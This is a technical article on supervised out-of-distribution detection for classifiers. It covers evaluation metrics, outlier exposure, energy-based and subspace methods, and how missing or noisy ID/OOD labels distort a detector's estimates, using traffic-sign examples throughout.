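# Supervised out-of-distribution detection and its dependence on complete labels

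## What supervised out-of-distribution detection is

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from the data a machine-learning system was trained on. Most work concerns classifiers, which assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none fits. An OOD detector works beside the classifier, or as part of it, and flags out-of-distribution inputs so that the system can withhold its answer or hand over to a person. A supervised OOD detector learns to do this from examples labelled in advance as in-distribution or out-of-distribution.

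*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2021 survey, places the task in one framework with anomaly detection, novelty detection, outlier detection and open-set recognition, which are closely related tasks with older names. These tasks differ in details such as whether the system must also sort the familiar inputs into classes.

### A sign that is not on the list

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) uses a dataset of about 40,000 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. A classifier trained on those images would still assign a Chinese sign to one of the 43 classes, because its last step, the softmax function, turns the network's outputs into class probabilities that sum to one. In *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018) suspect that this step is why neural networks are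 so often overconfident about kinds of input that were not in their training data. They give the example of a car that encounters a local type of sign missing from its training data, misclassifies it and acts on the error.

Some recognisers can return "unknown" instead of assigning every sign to a known class. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes an in-vehicle system with 41 sign classes that returned "unknown" with 91% confidence for a directional board whose format was not in its training data. This is a single illustrative frame, so it doesn't show how often the system gets such boards right.

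In-distribution (ID) data are inputs of the kind that the developers built and trained the system to handle. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from elsewhere, such as an unknown class, a faulty sensor or a new environment. This distinction has at least two exact definitions. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines an input *x* as OOD if its probability density under the ID distribution falls below a cutoff (*p*(*x*) < ε). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, applies the term to whole distributions. It defines a distribution as OOD if, for any fraction below 1, some region holds at least that fraction of the distribution's probability and practically none of the ID distribution's. Photographs of cars are OOD for an animal classifier in this sense.

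The choice between a density cutoff and a list of classes matters for rare inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) compares two signs that a European car might encounter. A Chinese sign lies outside the car's operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its makers claim safety. A rare European sign lies inside that domain, but the model's training data may include too few pictures for the model to learn it, so the paper counts it as OOD relative to the model. A density cutoff could also classify the rare sign as OOD, while a rule based on the list of classes would classify it as ID.

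Changed conditions raise the same difficulty. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the usual benchmark convention that an input is OOD if it belongs to a new class, but not if only the lighting or image quality is new, because the classifier should handle those changes. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution. Safety engineers may still want the detector to flag images from a blurred camera. Whoever labels data for a supervised detector has to decide first whether such images count as OOD, since the detector will learn whichever rule the labels follow.

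OOD inputs are also classed as near if they closely resemble the ID data and far if they plainly do not. For the German classifier, a foreign sign is near and a patch of hedge is far. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, Zhang and colleagues treat photographs of other objects as near and handwritten digits or textures as far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for this distinction, so they group its outlier datasets by how hard they are to detect, and "near" means little more than "difficult".

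### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input an ID score, which is higher for inputs that are more likely to be ID. It accepts inputs that score at or above a threshold as ID and rejects the rest as OOD. A simple ID score is the classifier's highest class probability, on the assumption that a classifier will be less sure of a sign it has never seen. Developers typically set the threshold so that 95% of held-out ID inputs score at or above it, which requires no OOD data. Some papers, including Kirchheim and Ortmeier's, instead use an outlier score, which is higher for inputs that are more likely to be OOD. Negating it gives an ID score.

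AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of the two most common metrics in the literature. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. Suppose three German signs (ID) score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three foreign signs (OOD) score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The German sign scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 89%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

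FPR95, the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, measures a detector's performance at a single threshold. *In or Out?* (2023) defines it as the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. If 200 of 1,000 OOD inputs pass that threshold, FPR95 is 20%. Lower values are better.

Neither FPR95 nor AUROC determines the other. With an FPR95 of 20%, at least 95% × 80% = 76% of the pairs must be in the right order, and at least 5% × 20% = 1% must be in the wrong order, so the AUROC could be anything from 76% to 99%. In Masana and colleagues' traffic-sign results, ODIN, a detector that adjusts an ordinary classifier's probabilities, had an AUROC of 96.43% against patches of roadside background but accepted 22.42% of those patches at the 95% threshold. It accepted only 8.74% of the unfamiliar signs, so outliers that are far from the training data are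 not always easier to detect.

A detector in use runs at one threshold and pays for its false alarms there, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and reward, points out. How much it pays depends on how common OOD inputs are, which neither AUROC nor FPR95 takes into account. Take the detector with an FPR95 of 20% and give it 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD:

| | OOD inputs | ID inputs | Total |
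|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected (alarm) | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Accepted | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 80 of the 100 outliers and raises 495 false alarms, so about 14% of its alarms are correct. If 10% of the inputs were OOD, 64% of its alarms would be correct at the same threshold. For this reason, the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) reports precision-based results separately for each share of OOD inputs. A threshold that accepts 99% of ID inputs would cut the false alarms in the table to 99 but would miss more outliers.

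FPR95 also has a second meaning. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. The two figures can differ considerably for the same detector, so anyone comparing papers has to check which one each paper reports. AUROC is the same either way.

### Which labels the detector learns from

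Hodge and colleagues sort detectors by the labels available during training. In their notation, a supervised detector learns from pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is an input and *y* is either ID or OOD. The term "semi-supervised" covers two rather different arrangements, which the table lists separately.

| Kind of detector | ID/OOD labels in training | Training data for the sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
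| Supervised | Every example has one | German signs marked ID; foreign signs and background patches marked OOD |
| Semi-supervised, partial labels | Only some examples have one | A large store of camera images, a few of them marked |
| Semi-supervised, ID only | None written down, but every example counts as ID | German signs alone |
| Unsupervised | None | Unsorted camera images, which the detector judges by distance or density |

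Terminology is inconsistent. Hofmann and colleagues call training on ID data alone "unsupervised", while Hodge and colleagues call it "semi-supervised". The difference matters because somebody had to sort the data to keep outliers out of an ID-only set.

"Supervised" can also describe an ordinary classifier, but its labels name the ID class (stop sign, speed limit) and carry no information about what lies outside those classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) calls detectors built on such classifiers "fundamentally flawed". It argues that a classifier's uncertainty reflects how hard it is to choose between known labels, whereas OOD detection depends on whether the input comes from a different distribution. For example, a foreign sign can still look very much like exactly one of the 43 known classes. If this argument is right, it is a reason to want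 ID/OOD labels, which directly mark whether an input is OOD, but it doesn't show that a limited set of them will be enough.

### Expected outliers and stand-ins

The OOD examples in a detector's training set are called its training outliers. When developers know which outliers will appear in use, they can collect examples of them. For instance, a carmaker that sells near a border can photograph the neighbouring country's signs and label them OOD. Otherwise, developers use auxiliary outliers, which are taken from a broad collection that stands in for the outliers they can't foresee.

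Papers use "supervised" both for training on the outliers of interest and for training on auxiliary data that stands in for them. Hofmann and colleagues first describe their supervised setting as one where "some OOD data of interest" is available, then train with auxiliary data. They explain that outliers fully representative of those met in use are hard to find, and that even stand-ins can be scarce. For example, a factory can easily record its machines running normally, but the machines seldom break, so it has few recordings of varied defects.

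Kirchheim and Ortmeier also use "supervised" for training with stand-ins. Their detector checks whether an image obeys rules such as "a stop sign is a red octagon" and combines the result with the scores of several neural networks. They then add a network trained to separate ID images from the stand-ins, a general collection of tiny photographs. With this network, the AUROC rose from 99.89% to 99.95% on German traffic signs and from 90.42% to 97.42% on a harder dataset of faces. The test outliers were random noise and images from collections of scenes, everyday objects, and plants and animals. The tests included no collection of foreign road signs, so the traffic-sign result doesn't show how the detector would treat the Chinese sign.

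Zhang and colleagues forbid any overlap between the classes of the training outliers and those of the test outliers. An earlier version of their benchmark allowed it, which they say turned OOD detection into "a trivial supervised classification problem". The ban makes sense for a benchmark about unforeseen inputs. For the carmaker at the border, however, the overlap is real, and the developers should use it. Unseen outliers, meaning OOD inputs of a kind absent from the training outliers, are the hard case in both settings.

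### The claim and its conditions

Hodge and colleagues give the common view that supervised approaches "tend to outperform unsupervised or semi-supervised" ones because ground truth is available. They add that, to work effectively, these approaches need "complete, relevant, accurate, and fully-labelled training data", with no OOD examples among the ID data and good coverage of the training distribution. They give no figures at this point and cite an older study for these conditions.

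The simplest supervised detector is a two-class classifier that separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution examples. *Out-of-distribution II*, a tutorial from RBC Borealis, the research arm of a Canadian bank, reports that this approach does not work well in practice because the example outliers "do not span the entire possible space". It recommends using labelled outliers to adjust or calibrate another kind of detector.

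The two positions are compatible if the advantage of supervised detection depends on having complete labels. When the outliers in training are of the same kinds as those the system meets in use, the task is ordinary classification, and methods that use labels should easily outperform those that don't. When the kinds differ, more labels of the kinds already in training may not help. Hodge and colleagues explicitly ask for coverage of the ID data, which developers can at least work towards because they decide what the system is for, but nobody can list everything that falls outside it. The claim for supervised detection is therefore strongest for systems that face only a few kinds of outlier, all known beforehand, and it needs evidence for other systems.

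Training data can fall short of these conditions in three separate ways.

Labels are missing when the data contain outliers that nobody has marked. For example, a fleet of cars might upload a million camera images that mix known signs, foreign signs and advertising boards. Sorting the images by hand would recover the missing labels. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) studies the case in which developers have labelled in-distribution data and an unlabelled mixture, but no separate set of outliers. Its method starts by picking out the likely outliers from the mixture.

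If an annotator mistakes a Chinese speed-limit sign for a German one and marks it ID, the mistake is ID/OOD label noise. It contaminates the ID set, so the detector learns to accept a sign it should reject. If the annotator labels a German 60 sign as 80, the mistake is class-label noise, because the class is wrong but the sign is still correctly marked ID. Class-label noise doesn't affect a two-class detector trained only on ID/OOD labels, which never uses the class. It may make a detector that relies on the classifier's probabilities worse, since the classifier learned from the error.

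Data have **poor coverage** when every label is present and correct but some kind of input that occurs in use is rare or missing. A detector may reject a rare European sign, which is ID, because its training data contain so few. Masana and colleagues tested a case where OOD inputs were missing. Their detector, trained on Chinese traffic signs without any outliers, accepted 5.23% of signs from unfamiliar classes at the 95% threshold. When they trained it with background patches as outliers, it accepted only 0.01% of background but 8.65% of the unfamiliar signs. Those figures come from a single random division of the sign classes, which kept very similar signs together. Over ten random divisions without that restriction, training on background left the detection of unfamiliar signs almost unchanged. The harm may therefore be particular to the first division, but the background patches did not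 help with unfamiliar signs in either case.

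## How the detectors are trained and what they estimate

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the desired ones. Supervised OOD detectors differ mainly in the output their developers want for a training outlier. A two-class detector should output "OOD". A classifier with 43 sign classes has no "OOD" output, so its developers must either add one or express "none of these" through the existing outputs.

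*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) works out what the main losses lead to in the ideal case, where data is unlimited and the network reaches the lowest possible loss. Several methods that look different estimate the same probability there. Real networks only approximate this ideal and may approach it very slowly.

### The binary discriminator

A binary discriminator takes an input *x* and outputs a number *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that *x* is ID. Each ID example adds −log *s*(*x*) to the loss, and each OOD example adds −log(1 − *s*(*x*)). With natural logarithms, a German sign that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most. Over the whole training set, the loss is

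*p*(i) × ID average of [−log *s*(*x*)] + *p*(o) × OOD average of [−log(1 − *s*(*x*))]

where *p*(i) and *p*(o) are the shares of ID and OOD examples in the training mixture.

To find the best possible output, take all the training examples that look like *x*, and let *q* be the share of them that are ID. Their average loss is −*q* log *s* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *s*). Its derivative with respect to *s* is −*q*/*s* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *s*), which is zero when *s* = *q*. The best discriminator therefore outputs the share of ID examples among those that look like *x*. Bayes' rule gives this share as

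*p*(i|*x*) = *p*(*x*|i)*p*(i) / [*p*(*x*|i)*p*(i) + *p*(*x*|o)*p*(o)]

Here *p*(*x*|i) is how common inputs like *x* are among the ID data, and *p*(*x*|o) is how common they are among the training outliers. If images like *x* are four times as common among German signs as among the training outliers, and the two sets have equal weight, the best output is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

No score can do better than *p*(i|*x*) if the outliers the detector meets in use follow the same distribution as the training outliers. The carmaker at the border is roughly in this position. For other developers, the score is still a comparison with the training outliers, so it may work poorly on the outliers that turn up. Bitterwolf and colleagues also warn that if developers resize the ID and outlier images by different methods, a discriminator can separate its training data perfectly on that difference alone and then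 fail on new outliers.

### Class weights and thresholds

The two training sets are rarely the same size, so developers multiply the outliers' part of the loss by a weight λ = *p*(o)/*p*(i). They typically set λ to 1, which balances the two sets. The best discriminator outputs *r*/(*r* + λ), where *r* is the ratio *p*(*x*|i)/*p*(*x*|o). This output rises with *r* for any λ, so the weight changes the discriminator's scores but not how it ranks inputs.

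AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how a score orders the inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC on every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions if and only if each is a strictly increasing function of the other. Two such scores also have the same FPR95. They can therefore treat scores with very different formulas as equivalent.

The weight matters to anyone who reads the score as a probability. Suppose that accepting an outlier is nine times as bad as rejecting an ID input. The system should then accept an input only if its probability of being ID is above 90%. If half of the inputs in use are OOD, as in balanced training, the system should reject the image that scored 0.8. If only 1% are OOD, the image's odds of being ID are 4 × 99 = 396 to 1, or 99.7%, and the system should accept it. This correction assumes that the outliers in use resemble those in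 training.

The usual threshold, which accepts 95% of held-out ID inputs, avoids the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. However, it doesn't account for how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### An extra class for outliers

Developers who want one network to classify inputs and detect outliers can add a background class. A classifier with *K* classes gets one more output, and every training outlier carries the label *K* + 1. If *f*(*k*|*x*) is the probability that the network assigns to class *k*, and *y* is the correct class, the loss is

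*p*(i) × ID average of [−log *f*(*y*|*x*)] + *p*(o) × OOD average of [−log *f*(*K*+1|*x*)]

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for classifiers, with one more class. In the ideal case, the background class gets probability 1 − *p*(i|*x*), and each real class *k* gets *p*(i|*x*) × *p*(*k*|*x*,i), where *p*(*k*|*x*,i) is the probability of class *k* given that the input is ID. An image with an 80% chance of being ID, and a 60% chance of being a stop sign if it is, gets 0.48 for "stop sign" and 0.20 for "background". One minus the background probability equals the binary discriminator's score.

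A single background class has to cover outliers as different as hedges and foreign signs. If the training outliers have class labels, developers can give each class its own output and add up the outlier probabilities. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that a detector of unfamiliar skin diseases did much better with separate outlier classes than methods that combined them into one class. This approach needs more detailed labels than just ID or OOD.

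Bitterwolf and colleagues propose a similar method, in which the classifier and a binary discriminator share all layers except the last. The loss adds the classifier's cross-entropy to the discriminator's loss. The discriminator's output is separate from the class probabilities, so it can also be trained on ID images without class labels. In their experiments, both parts worked better when trained together than separately.

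### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added no output at all. They took an ordinary trained classifier and trained it further to spread its probabilities evenly on auxiliary outliers. The loss is

ID average of [−log *f*(*y*|*x*)] + λ × outlier average of [−(1/*K*) × sum over *k* of log *f*(*k*|*x*)]

The second bracket is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution, which gives every class 1/*K*, and the classifier's prediction. With ten classes, an outlier adds 4.15 to the average if the classifier gives one class 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The outlier adds 2.30, the lowest possible value, if the classifier gives every class 0.1. After training, the ID score is the highest class probability, as in an ordinary classifier.

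For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images, and removed the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. Ten more passes of training with these outliers raised the average AUROC on other collections of outliers from 89.3% to 97.8%. FPR95, which in their paper is the share of ID images wrongly rejected, fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. For CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the average AUROC rose from 73.1% to 87.9%. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, training with Wikipedia sentences as outliers raised it from 82.7% to 97.7%.

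They set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, using validation outliers separate from the test outliers, and chose values that hardly affected the classifier's accuracy. The method is meant for unforeseen outliers, but tuning it still involved some labelled ones.

The same idea applies to other detectors. In a density model, the extra term can be a ranking loss that pushes the density of ID examples above that of outliers by a margin. Some classifiers have a separate branch that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. Hendrycks and colleagues trained such a branch to output low values on outliers, which raised its AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 86.9% to 93.7%.

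Bitterwolf and colleagues derive what outlier exposure estimates. Among the training examples that look like *x*, a share *p*(i|*x*) carry a class label and the rest carry the uniform target. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average of these targets, so the ideal classifier gives class *y* the probability

*p*(i|*x*) × *p*(*y*|*x*,i) + (1 − *p*(i|*x*))/*K*

In this formula, λ takes the place of *p*(o)/*p*(i), so λ = 0.5 corresponds to a mixture in which a third of the examples are outliers.

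### Energy fine-tuning with margins

A classifier's softmax step discards some information. The raw outputs before it, called logits, can all rise by 5 without changing any class probability. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use this freedom to store the ID score in the overall level of the logits. They define the energy of an input as

*E*(*x*) = −log [sum over *k* of exp(logit *k*)]

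With ten classes, one logit of 10 and nine of 0 give an energy of −10.0, while ten logits of 0 give −2.3. Low energy indicates an ID input, so the ID score is −*E*(*x*).

Training lowers the energy of ID examples to a margin *m*ᵢₙ and raises that of outliers to a higher margin *m*ₒᵤₜ. As Bitterwolf and colleagues set it out, the loss is

class cross-entropy + λ × {ID average of [max(0, *E*(*x*) − *m*ᵢₙ)²] + outlier average of [max(0, *m*ₒᵤₜ − *E*(*x*))²]}

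With margins of −20 for ID examples and −5 for outliers, an ID example with an energy of −18 is 2 too high and adds 2² = 4 to the loss. An outlier at −12 is 7 too low and adds 7² = 49, and an outlier at −3 adds nothing. Without the margins, training could keep lowering the loss forever by driving the energies further apart. The weight λ now balances the energy terms against the classification loss, whereas before it balanced the outliers against the ID data.

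For an input of uncertain origin, the two penalties pull in opposite directions. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best energy as a weighted average of the margins:

*E*(*x*) = *p*(i|*x*) × *m*ᵢₙ + (1 − *p*(i|*x*)) × *m*ₒᵤₜ

With the margins above, an input with *p*(i|*x*) = 0.8 should have an energy of −17, and one with 0.6 an energy of −14. The score −*E*(*x*) rises with *p*(i|*x*), so the ideal energy detector ranks inputs as the ideal binary discriminator does. The class probabilities stay as accurate as in ordinary training, because the network can reach the right energy by adding the same amount to every logit.

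### Detectors fitted to a finished classifier

These methods all train the network that detects the outliers. A team that has bought or already certified its classifier may prefer to leave it unchanged and fit a second model, called a supervised wrapper, to its outputs. The wrapper's inputs might be the highest class probability, the gap between the top two classes, the energy and some distances to the training data, and its labels are ID and OOD. One way to fit it is gradient boosting, which builds a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The ID examples should be images that the classifier did not train on, because networks usually assign higher confidence to their own training images than to new ones.

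When trained with the same loss as a binary discriminator, the best possible wrapper outputs the share of ID examples among inputs that produce the same classifier outputs. This is coarser than *p*(i|*x*). If a foreign sign and a German sign produce identical outputs, no wrapper can separate them, however many labels it is trained on.

The Mahalanobis detector, an established method, has a supervised part of this kind. It measures how far an input's features, the values computed inside the network, lie from the nearest class average, and scales the distance by how widely the ID features spread in each direction. The version that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested computes this distance at several layers and uses training outliers to weight the layers.

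The features can limit how well a wrapper works. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* trained a linear two-class model, the "Oracle", on labelled ID and OOD features from each of four ImageNet classifiers, and tested it on held-out examples from the same sources. Even with this training, the Oracle could not cleanly separate the harder outliers from the ID images. The paper treats the remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses those features. That goes a little too far, because a linear model can miss a curved boundary that boosted trees would find. But where ID and OOD features coincide, only retraining the network can help.

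### Three scores that rank inputs differently

Bitterwolf and colleagues reduce the supervised methods to three scores. Here max *p*(*y*|*x*,i) is the top class probability given that the input is ID.

*s*₁(*x*) = *p*(i|*x*)

*s*₂(*x*) = *p*(i|*x*) × max *p*(*y*|*x*,i)

*s*₃(*x*) = *p*(i|*x*) × [max *p*(*y*|*x*,i) − 1/*K*] + 1/*K*

The binary discriminator and energy training rank inputs by *s*₁. A network with a background class also gives *s*₁ if developers use one minus the background probability as the score, and *s*₂ if they use the highest probability among the real classes. The highest class probability after outlier exposure is *s*₃. Both *s*₂ and *s*₃ also depend on the classifier's confidence.

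The mixture can reverse the order of two inputs. For example, a ten-class classifier might receive two images. Image A is probably ID but hard to classify, like a German speed-limit sign half hidden by a branch. Image B is less likely to be ID, but if it is ID, its class is almost certain.

| Image | ID probability | Top class probability if ID | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
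| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The discriminator ranks A above B, and the other two scores rank B above A. If the training outliers are representative, *s*₁ gives the better ranking. Otherwise, the ID probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60 may be unreliable, and the classifier's confidence adds evidence that doesn't come from the outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend *s*₂ as the safest choice when developers don't know what to expect, although the three scores performed similarly in most of their experiments.

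Class weights also matter more for the mixed scores because they can change the ranking. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowers the ID probabilities of A and B to 0.29 and 0.13. The discriminator still ranks A first, and the other scores now do too, with *s*₃ at 0.24 for A and 0.21 for B. A developer who tunes λ for outlier exposure therefore also changes how much the classifier's confidence affects the mixed scores.

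An invented example in the same paper shows outlier exposure failing completely. A classifier is trained to identify the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin differs by country and the other is the same everywhere, and half the training photographs show the common side. The training outliers are poker chips. The common side gives no clue to the country, so the best classifier gives every country the same probability. Outlier exposure trains it to do the same for poker chips. With ten countries, *s*₃ is 0.1 for both, so it cannot distinguish them. A binary discriminator separates them easily, with *s*₁ at 1 for the coin and 0 for the chip.

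*s*₂ gives the coin 0.1 and the chip 0, which separates them. But it only partly solves the problem, because an outlier with an ID probability of 0.2 and a top class probability of 0.9 would score 0.18 and rank above the coin. The coin's low score is acceptable if the system is meant to withhold unreliable answers, since the classifier shouldn't name a country from the common side anyway. But if the system is meant to detect foreign objects, outlier exposure either raises a false alarm on half of all coins or misses the chips.

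### What detectors without outliers estimate

A natural way to do without outliers is to estimate the density *p*(*x*|i) and reject inputs where it is low. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that this amounts to using a particular set of outliers. Suppose that the training outliers are images of uniform noise, in which every pixel value is equally likely. With pixel values between 0 and 1, their density is 1 everywhere. Substituting this into the formula for the best discriminator gives

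*p*(i|*x*) = *p*(*x*|i) / [*p*(*x*|i) + λ]

which rises with *p*(*x*|i). Ranking inputs by their density is therefore the same as ranking them with an ideal discriminator trained against noise.

Noise almost never looks like a photograph, so separating it from German signs requires little knowledge of signs. On CIFAR-10, both a density model and a discriminator trained against uniform noise rejected that noise perfectly but averaged close to chance on seven other kinds of outlier. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise for outlier exposure, the classifier quickly memorised the pattern and got no better at detecting new outliers.

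Some density methods divide *p*(*x*|i) by the density from a second model, trained for example on ID images with some pixels changed. By the same reasoning, this ratio ranks inputs in the same order as a discriminator trained to tell ID images from the altered ones. In the ideal case, density methods therefore differ from supervised ones mainly in the outliers they implicitly compare ID images with. Those outliers are a much worse substitute for foreign signs than a varied set of photographs is.

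Detectors that rely on an ordinary classifier have a different weakness, because the classifier's uncertainty is only about which known class an input belongs to. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that this leads to errors in both directions. The German sign behind the branch is ID but hard to classify, while a classifier of cars and trucks may confidently label a dog if the dog's features match those that distinguish trucks from cars.

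Measuring distances between features doesn't necessarily help, because training doesn't push a network to learn features that its task doesn't need. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a Mahalanobis detector used a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its AUROC for detecting dogs was 53.7%, barely above chance. Training hadn't required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features largely overlapped.

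Even when the useful features exist, a detector cannot identify them without examples of outliers. The paper used OOD data to select the most informative directions among the features of the four ImageNet classifiers, which raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. In one of the classifiers, however, the selection helped only with the kind of outlier used to make it. The 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from unfamiliar classes, made detection worse on textures and on plants and animals.

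The paper is also sceptical of training with outliers, arguing that neither outlier exposure nor an added "unseen" class directly addresses whether an input comes from a different distribution. The objection fits outlier exposure well, since *s*₃ still contains the classifier's confidence, and the coin example shows the harm this can do. It is weaker against a background class scored by *s*₁, which does estimate whether an input is ID or comes from the training outliers. The objection still applies there only because the training outliers are not the same as everything outside the ID distribution.

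### Changing the target or the features

Two methods from 2026 keep the auxiliary outliers but change what the network learns from them. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, object to the uniform target because it discards information about which classes an outlier resembles more. If a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks trains on a school bus, its prediction should be uncertain but still reflect that a bus is more like a truck than a cat.

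Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the classifier's own prediction, computed by dividing the logits by a temperature *T* before the softmax. If the bus has logits of 1 for cat, 1 for dog and 4 for truck, the predicted probabilities are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91. With *T* = 4, the target becomes 0.24, 0.24 and 0.51. Training moves the prediction towards this target and repeatedly recomputes the target from the flatter prediction, so the truck probability falls more gradually than it would with a uniform target. Standard outlier exposure corresponds to an infinite temperature.

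The outlier part of the loss has two terms. The first measures how far the softened prediction is from uniform, which pushes the temperature *T* up. The second measures how far the actual prediction is from the softened one. The network learns *T*, which is kept between 1 and 10, during training and doesn't use it afterwards.

Wan and colleagues support the change with an upper bound on the gap between the average scores of ID data and outliers. The bound rises and then falls as training flattens the outlier predictions. An upper bound only limits how large the gap can be, so the case for the method depends more on the experiments. Compared with standard outlier exposure, learning the temperature together with the network's other weights lowered FPR95 for CIFAR-10 from 19.84% to 17.44% on near outliers and from 13.13% to 10.62% on far ones. For CIFAR-100, FPR95 hardly changed on near outliers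 (30.73% to 30.09%) but fell from 54.82% to 46.12% on far ones.

The temperature appears to matter. With a fixed value of 4.5, FPR95 on CIFAR-10's far outliers was 11.35%, close to the learned version's result, but values of 3.5 and 5.5 gave about 14%, slightly worse than the uniform target. Even with its better target, the new method had a higher average FPR95 (41.95%) on ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, than two methods trained without any outliers, T2FNorm (40.45%) and LogitNorm (41.56%). Those two methods were better on far outliers and worse on near ones.

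Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work on the features instead of the class probabilities. Their method, RecOE, learns two subspaces, which are small sets of directions in the feature space. One should capture how ID features vary and the other how the features of auxiliary outliers vary. To test an input, the detector projects its features onto each subspace and measures what is lost, the reconstruction error:

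*E*ⱼ(*x*) = ‖*z* − *U*ⱼ*U*ⱼᵀ*z*‖²

Here *z* is the feature vector, scaled to length 1 and centred on the average for that subspace, and *U*ⱼ contains the subspace's directions. *E* is an error, not an energy. The ID score is the error in the outlier subspace minus the error in the ID subspace. An input with an error of 0.3 in the ID subspace and 0.8 in the outlier subspace scores 0.5, which suggests that it is ID.

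The loss has four terms. The first is the usual cross-entropy for the ID classes. A fitting term adds the error of each example in its own subspace, and a separation term adds max(0, *m* − error) for each example in the other subspace, which penalises errors below a margin *m*. The last term penalises directions that the two subspaces share. Training adjusts the network and the subspaces together, so the features can change to make the two groups easier to separate. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the separation term raised FPR95 from 4.36% to 29.19%, and leaving out the fitting term raised it to 14.89%. Leaving out the penalty for shared directions made little difference.

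Standard outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 13.76% on the same CIFAR-10 test. On ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, Shen and colleagues report 36.32% for RecOE and 61.94% for outlier exposure. Mahalanobis++, a distance method that uses no outliers, reached 49.54%, so it did better there than standard outlier exposure. A version of RecOE that left the network unchanged and learned only the subspaces, much like a supervised wrapper, reached 46.78% and needed about a tenth of the training time. Most of RecOE's improvement over Mahalanobis++ therefore came from using the labelled outliers to change the network's features.

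The advantage was less clear when the ID data and the outliers came from the same source. Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as training outliers. Compared with outlier exposure, RecOE reduced FPR95, the false positive rate at the usual threshold, from 69.17% to 63.57%. However, its AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, was worse, falling from 85.78% to 80.78%.

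## Theory: what missing, wrong or partial data do to a detector

For a given input, the ideal discriminator outputs the fraction of similar training examples that are ID. Bad labels and gaps in the data both change that fraction, and in simple cases basic probability gives the size of the change. The algebra is easier with the OOD probability *q*(*x*) = 1 − *p*(i|*x*), the true chance that an input like *x* is an outlier. These calculations assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, so more data of the same quality won't remove the errors they predict.

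### Missing labels

Suppose a carmaker collects 10,000 camera images, of which 1,000 are outliers. Annotators mark 400 of the outliers. The other 600 stay in the data that the carmaker treats as ID.

Elkan and Noto encountered this problem in molecular biology (*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, 2008). A specialised database lists proteins known to have a certain function, but nobody keeps a list of proteins that lack it, and a general database contains both kinds. Their main assumption is that the labelled examples are "selected completely at random", meaning that every positive example has the same chance *c* of being labelled, whatever its features. If outliers are the positives and the carmaker's annotators labelled a random 40% of them, *c* is 0.4.

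Take 100 images that all look like *x*, of which 75 are outliers, so *q* = 0.75. The annotators mark 40% of the 75, which is 30. The remaining 45 outliers and the 25 ID images all count as ID, so the detector learns an OOD probability of 0.30. In general,

*p*(marked|*x*) = *p*(outlier|*x*) × *p*(marked|outlier, *x*) = *c* × *q*(*x*)

The first equality holds because annotators mark only outliers, and the second because they mark them at random.

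With *c* = 0.4, the output never exceeds 0.4, even for an image that is certainly an outlier. A developer who rejects images with an OOD probability above 0.5 would reject nothing. The ranking is still correct because multiplying every output by the same constant doesn't change their order. Dividing the outputs by *c* recovers the true probabilities. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.5*c* = 0.2 rejects the same images as applying the original threshold to the true probabilities.

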